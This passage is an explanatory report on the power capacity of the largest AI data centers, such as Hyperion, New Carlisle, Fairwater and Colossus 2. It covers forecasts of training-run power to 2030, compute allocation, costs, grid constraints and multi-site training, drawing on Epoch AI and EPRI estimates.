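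Hyperion, in Louisiana, is a much larger project that has not started operating. Meta announced it in December 2024 and has since given figures from 2 GW to an eventual 5 GW. By September 2026, three of its nine main buildings were complete. The local utility, Entergy, expects to finish two gas plants next to the campus, with a combined 1,508 MW, by the end of 2028, and another nearby in 2029. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026), updated on November 27, bases its projections on those dates, with 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW a year later. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI had projected a smaller site that would reach 1,632 MW in 2028.

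With cooling, a site with 2,064 MW of IT power would draw about 2.5 to 2.9 GW, well above Meta's lower figure but not much more than half of the upper one. Hyperion could open sooner if Meta finds power elsewhere before the gas plants are ready. Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center* lists a first phase of 1.5 GW in 2027, which now looks optimistic.

### New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin

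Amazon is building the New Carlisle campus in Indiana for Anthropic. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that it became "fully operational" in October 2025 and would ultimately draw 2.2 GW. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that only seven buildings were running then, with 398 MW of IT power. Even with cooling added, this was less than a quarter of the announced total. The site has since grown to 18 buildings. Epoch AI expects another 14 in March 2028, which would nearly double the site's capacity.

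Fairwater Wisconsin has the largest projected capacity in the table but only one operating building, which opened in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027 from four buildings. Microsoft then redesigned the northern part of the site for nine buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now projects 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW with cooling at a peak PUE of 1.2, in May 2028. That date assumes construction takes two years from when crews were grading the land. The regional grid operator was planning for only 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the area, so the site may need more grid capacity or on-site generation to reach the full projection.

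### Did the gigawatt sites arrive on time?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. The outcomes below are Epoch AI's later IT power estimates converted to facility power, using its estimate for Abilene and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 for the other sites.

| Site | Forecast | Estimated outcome |
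|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | At most 890 MW in late November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | At most 950 MW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

Every site was late, but New Carlisle and Colossus 2 still passed 1 GW within the seven months. Abilene probably did so in November, and the other two apparently had not by the end of that month. Epoch AI had called the Atlanta site, then listed as Microsoft Fayetteville, a borderline case, and both sites that fell short are close enough to 1 GW that an ordinary estimation error could change the result. These forecasts were made only two to eight months ahead, for sites already under construction, so projections for 2028 and 2029 could easily be off by a year.

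### How fast the single-site record is growing

In August 2024 the largest AI site was a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW of IT power. Colossus 1 passed it in February 2025 with 278 MW. New Carlisle took the record that June and reached 910 MW by March 2026, and Colossus 2 passed it three months later with 946 MW. Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3x per year. Growth from the first record to the latest estimate of 1,246 MW works out to about 2.0x per year. The power of the largest training runs has grown at a similar rate, 2.1x per year.

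Computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months, or 3.3x per year. With power growing 2.3x per year, computing capacity per watt rose about 1.4x per year, in line with the improvement in the chips' energy efficiency. Computing capacity also depends on the type of chip. New Carlisle has over 200 MW more than Abilene, but its Amazon chips provide the computing capacity of about 818,000 H100s, compared with 1,019,000 for the Nvidia chips at Abilene.

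The computing trend is the less certain of the two. It is based on ten record-setting estimates. When Epoch AI varied the data at random to reflect likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x per year. Two of the ten estimates were for Prometheus, including one equivalent to 760,000 H100s in May 2026. Epoch AI has since cut its estimate for that month to 419,000, which would not have been a record.

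Known projects imply that power will grow more slowly from here. If the record kept doubling every ten months from June 2026, it would reach about 4.7 GW by May 2028. Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to lead at that point with less than half of that power. Epoch AI only includes future sites where construction has begun, so it will miss any that companies start soon and build quickly. Colossus 2, which began with an existing building, reached 946 MW less than 16 months after crews started clearing the land beside that building.

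### Plans that go further

Announced capacity across the industry is far larger than these projections. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that half of all proposed data centers above 100 MW will be built and that half of those will reach their planned capacity, so only 25 percent of the planned power will be used. Even on those assumptions, 25 percent is probably too low, because a campus that falls short of its plan still uses some power. The estimate also covers proposals of every kind, many at a much earlier stage than the sites in the first table.

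SpaceX has the most ambitious plan. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the company raised its 2027 target from 10 GW to about 13 GW across multiple sites. They consider the target possible and say they have identified more than 9 GW of it, but only 3.6 GW was under construction in early November. For comparison, all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, built by many companies over several years, have a combined facility power of 20.4 GW.

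## How much of a site does one training run use, and how large could runs be by 2030?

The largest AI sites passed 1 GW of facility power in 2026, but the largest training run with a published power estimate, Grok 3, needed only 110 to 150 MW. Part of that gap comes from missing data on recent runs, and the rest from runs that don't use a whole site. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Even 4 GW is more than Epoch AI projects for any single site it tracks.

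### Why a site's capacity is not a run's draw

Several companies may share a site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, and both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of the two Fairwater campuses. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceXAI therefore can't use all of Colossus 2 for its own training run while that agreement lasts.

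A site with only one user also does more than one kind of work. New Carlisle could reportedly support a single massive run, but EPRI notes that Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary. Companies may build more capacity than they expect to need for training, to keep the option of larger runs. When a run ends after a few months, the chips are too expensive to leave idle, so the site keeps drawing power for other work.

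The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, so they also need a fast enough network. Inference does not need large networked clusters, so a site may have enough power for a very large run but lack the network to host one. Published power figures don't show whether a site's buildings form one cluster or several.

### How developers divide their compute

The best evidence on final training runs, the ones that produce released models, comes from company spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6 percent going to final runs. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models accounted for most of the rest. The final-run share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed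 their spending when they went public. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of video models, and excluding those models lowers it to about 12 percent.

Inference takes another large part of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and about $2.7 billion on inference, a 60/40 split. In older disclosures, inference had the larger share. Google reported in 2022 that inference had used 60 percent of its machine learning energy over three years, and Facebook allocated 70 percent of its AI power capacity to inference.

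Final training runs account for about 5 percent of a developer's compute over a year if they take a tenth of R&D compute and R&D takes half of the total. Epoch AI earlier described AI power demand as split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. That split is hard to reconcile with these later figures unless "training" includes much more than final runs.

A training run that uses a small share of a year's compute can still draw a lot of power while it lasts. For a developer that averages 1 GW over a year, roughly OpenAI's position in 2025, when its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, 5% is an average of 50 MW. If all of that went into one 100-day run, the run would draw 50 × 365 ÷ 100, or about 180 MW. This is only an illustration, since it combines shares from different years and treats spending as if it were power. Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep chips less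 busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

### The forecast to 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI published their forecast in August 2025. They started from the formula that divides compute growth by growth in efficiency and duration, and gave each input a range:

| Input | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | Trend in frontier models since 2018 |
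| Energy efficiency | 1.33x to 1.52x | Low: average of two trends for AI chips. High: adds a doubling over five years from 8-bit training |
| Run duration | 1.10x to 1.20x | Judgment that growth will slow from 1.26x to 1.5x |

They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value for each input, calculating the result and repeating this many times. The median result was power growth of 2.6x per year, and 80 percent of results fell between 2.2x and 2.9x. Combining the extremes in the table would give a range of 2.0x to 3.3x, but all three inputs are unlikely to take extreme values at once.

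EPRI describes the starting point as around 100 MW in early 2025, but the published range of 4 to 16 GW matches a start of about 80 MW, where the historical trend line stood. With the same growth rates, 2.2x to 2.9x a year, a 100 MW start leads to 5 to 21 GW at the beginning of 2030. The growth rate matters more than the starting point, because the gap between those rates compounds to a factor of four over five years.

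The median is higher than the historical 2.2x mainly because of duration. A run that can't last longer needs more chips, and so more power, to perform the same number of operations. If each year compute grows 4.2x and efficiency 1.42x, power grows 2.3x if duration keeps increasing by 26 percent, and 2.6x if it increases by only 15 percent. At 15 percent, a 100-day run in 2025 would become a 200-day run in 2030.

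A developer could instead respond to the limit on duration by letting training compute grow more slowly. If power kept growing at 2.2x per year, with efficiency and duration at the middle of their ranges, compute would grow 3.6x per year instead of 4.2x. EPRI acknowledges this possibility and offers the historical 2.2x as a more conservative forecast. Its calculation for AI supercomputers gives power growth of 1.95x per year, which would put the largest run at 2 to 3 GW in early 2030. The record for single-site power has grown 2.0x to 2.3x per year since 2024, so the lower part of the forecast looks more plausible for runs confined to one site.

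### What the trend implies for 2026 and 2027

Growth of 2.2x to 2.9x per year from 100 MW in early 2025 would bring the largest run to 0.4 to 0.7 GW in late 2026. New Carlisle has about 1.24 GW of facility power, using Epoch AI's estimate of 1,037 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2, so the run would need between a third and a little over half of the site. Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power in the same early-November list, or about 1.3 GW with cooling at a peak PUE of 1.4, so the run would need about 30 to 53 percent of it.

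These figures are extrapolations. There is certainly enough capacity for a run of 400 to 700 MW, but the record Poleg tracks was still just over 100 MW in August 2026.

In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, as much as all 13 sites in its database contained at the time. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power, that would take about 2 GW of IT power. If chips improved by 40 percent a year, their efficiency would about double by then, and the run would need about 1 GW, or 1.2 to 1.4 GW with cooling. This agrees fairly well with the 0.9 to 1.9 GW that EPRI's growth rates give for the same date.

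Few sites will be large enough for a run of this size. In Epoch AI's projections from around June 2026, only the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, passes 2.5 million H100-equivalents before the end of 2027, reaching 3.5 million in November. Google DeepMind's Goodnight site reaches 2.0 million in October. Microsoft's campus next to Stargate Abilene reaches 1.5 million. The two neighboring sites would have 2.5 million together, but OpenAI uses Stargate Abilene and Microsoft uses the other. Epoch AI originally expected all of Fairwater Wisconsin to be operating by September 2027, which would have made it large enough, but now expects this in May 2028. A run of this size in late 2027 would probably have to use nearly all of one exceptionally large site or parts of several.

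### Cost

In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an AI data center typically requires about $30 billion in capital per gigawatt of facility power. At that price, a cluster for a 4 GW run would cost $120 billion and one for a 16 GW run $480 billion. The chips remain useful after the run, so a developer could spread the cost over other uses, but someone would still have to pay the full amount up front.

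*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* explains why growth in frontier labs' compute could slow within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share, but that can't continue indefinitely. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would rise from 20 percent to about 80 percent in five years. After that, quadrupling each year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

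So far, spending has kept up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company's compute spending is growing 4x per year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. If final training runs use only around 5 percent of a developer's compute, the developer can also make them several times larger by postponing other work. It is less clear that it would want to, because experiments and paying customers need the same chips.

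### Is electricity the limiting factor?

Epoch AI's researchers generally think power will constrain AI less than most people expect. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) argues that US supply will probably keep up with demand. US power generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, so this is weak evidence that the US can't build more. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay extra for fast power, such as gas turbines. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply 76 GW more if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, or about 22 hours' worth, by partially shutting down when other demand peaks.

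There is a strong case on the other side. Fortune (2025) described the US grid as fragile and reported a warning from Goldman Sachs that the bottleneck could severely choke the AI industry's growth. In China, by contrast, the technology analyst Rui Ma found that people at AI hubs took the availability of energy for granted. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, although optimistic overall, collects much of the evidence for a constraint:

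- Requests to connect loads above 200 MW to the US grid take more than 55 months to process.
- John Ketchum, the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".
- Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.
- Even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

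Ostrovsky's argument is about national supply, while most of the opposing evidence is about how long a particular site must wait for power. Both can be correct, which fits what happened in 2026. Finished buildings at Meta's Prometheus site had no electricity for months, yet other sites still passed 1 GW. Local limits matter most for the largest runs. Ostrovsky's example of fast construction is the first 140 MW at Colossus 1, and a 4 GW run would need almost 30 times as much. The 76 GW of spare capacity is spread across the grid, so it is of little use to a single campus. EPRI did not model supply limits in detail and says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030.

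### Training across several sites

Developers could get around local limits by spreading one run over several campuses. Google has already done this with Gemini 1.5, which it trained on groups of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers, according to EPRI. Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, later said the data centers were in different metropolitan areas, but Google has not said how far apart they were. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

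To see how far the approach could go, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW run. It would use 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A total of 4,800 km of optical fiber would connect the sites. They would split each batch of data among themselves and then combine their results, as the GPUs within a single cluster do.

The design works only if this exchange is short compared with the computation. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion. That requires about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds in a 100-day run. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the data at 6 petabits per second takes about 200 more. The exchanges would therefore add at most 5 percent, or five days, to the run.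 Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

This result depends most on the assumed batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from published research and which is 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3. With batches of DeepSeek's size, the same run would have less than 0.3 seconds for each update, and exchanges over the same network could make it around 80 percent longer. However, developers now use a growing share of training to have models generate practice answers, which is easier to distribute than the initial training Epoch AI analyzed.

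Epoch AI does not expect these particular plants to be available, and each extra site has its own permits, labor market and points of failure. It expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and to combine sites only when they run out of alternatives, most likely for runs above 10 GW. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Google are already building connected gigawatt-scale data centers. If a developer trains a model across them, the run could use more power than the largest single site can supply.

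### How earlier forecasts compare so far

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the largest training clusters would need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The 2026 figure was right for sites, since New Carlisle and Colossus 2 both passed 1 GW that year, but there is no evidence that any training run used that much power. The 2028 figure looks much too high for a single site. Epoch AI's largest projection for that year is about 2.7 GW including cooling, so a 10 GW cluster would have to combine several campuses.

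In January 2025, RAND, a policy research organization, made a more cautious projection that a single run could need up to 1 GW at one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. Both figures fall within the range EPRI later gave. Sites with enough power for a 1 GW run opened about two years earlier than RAND projected one could be needed.

Anthropic made the highest near-term forecast, predicting in March 2025 that frontier runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027. That is more than twice what EPRI's growth rates imply for the end of that year. According to Epoch AI, some outside analysts expected Anthropic's entire fleet to reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. A 5 GW run in 2027 would therefore use most of the computing power they expected the company to have at the start of that year.

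If anything, forecasts of total AI capacity have been too low. EPRI and Epoch AI assumed about 10 GW worldwide in 2025, growing by 60 to 70 percent per year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the total at about 30 GW by the last quarter of 2025, although some of the difference may come from how the two estimates count chips and overheads.
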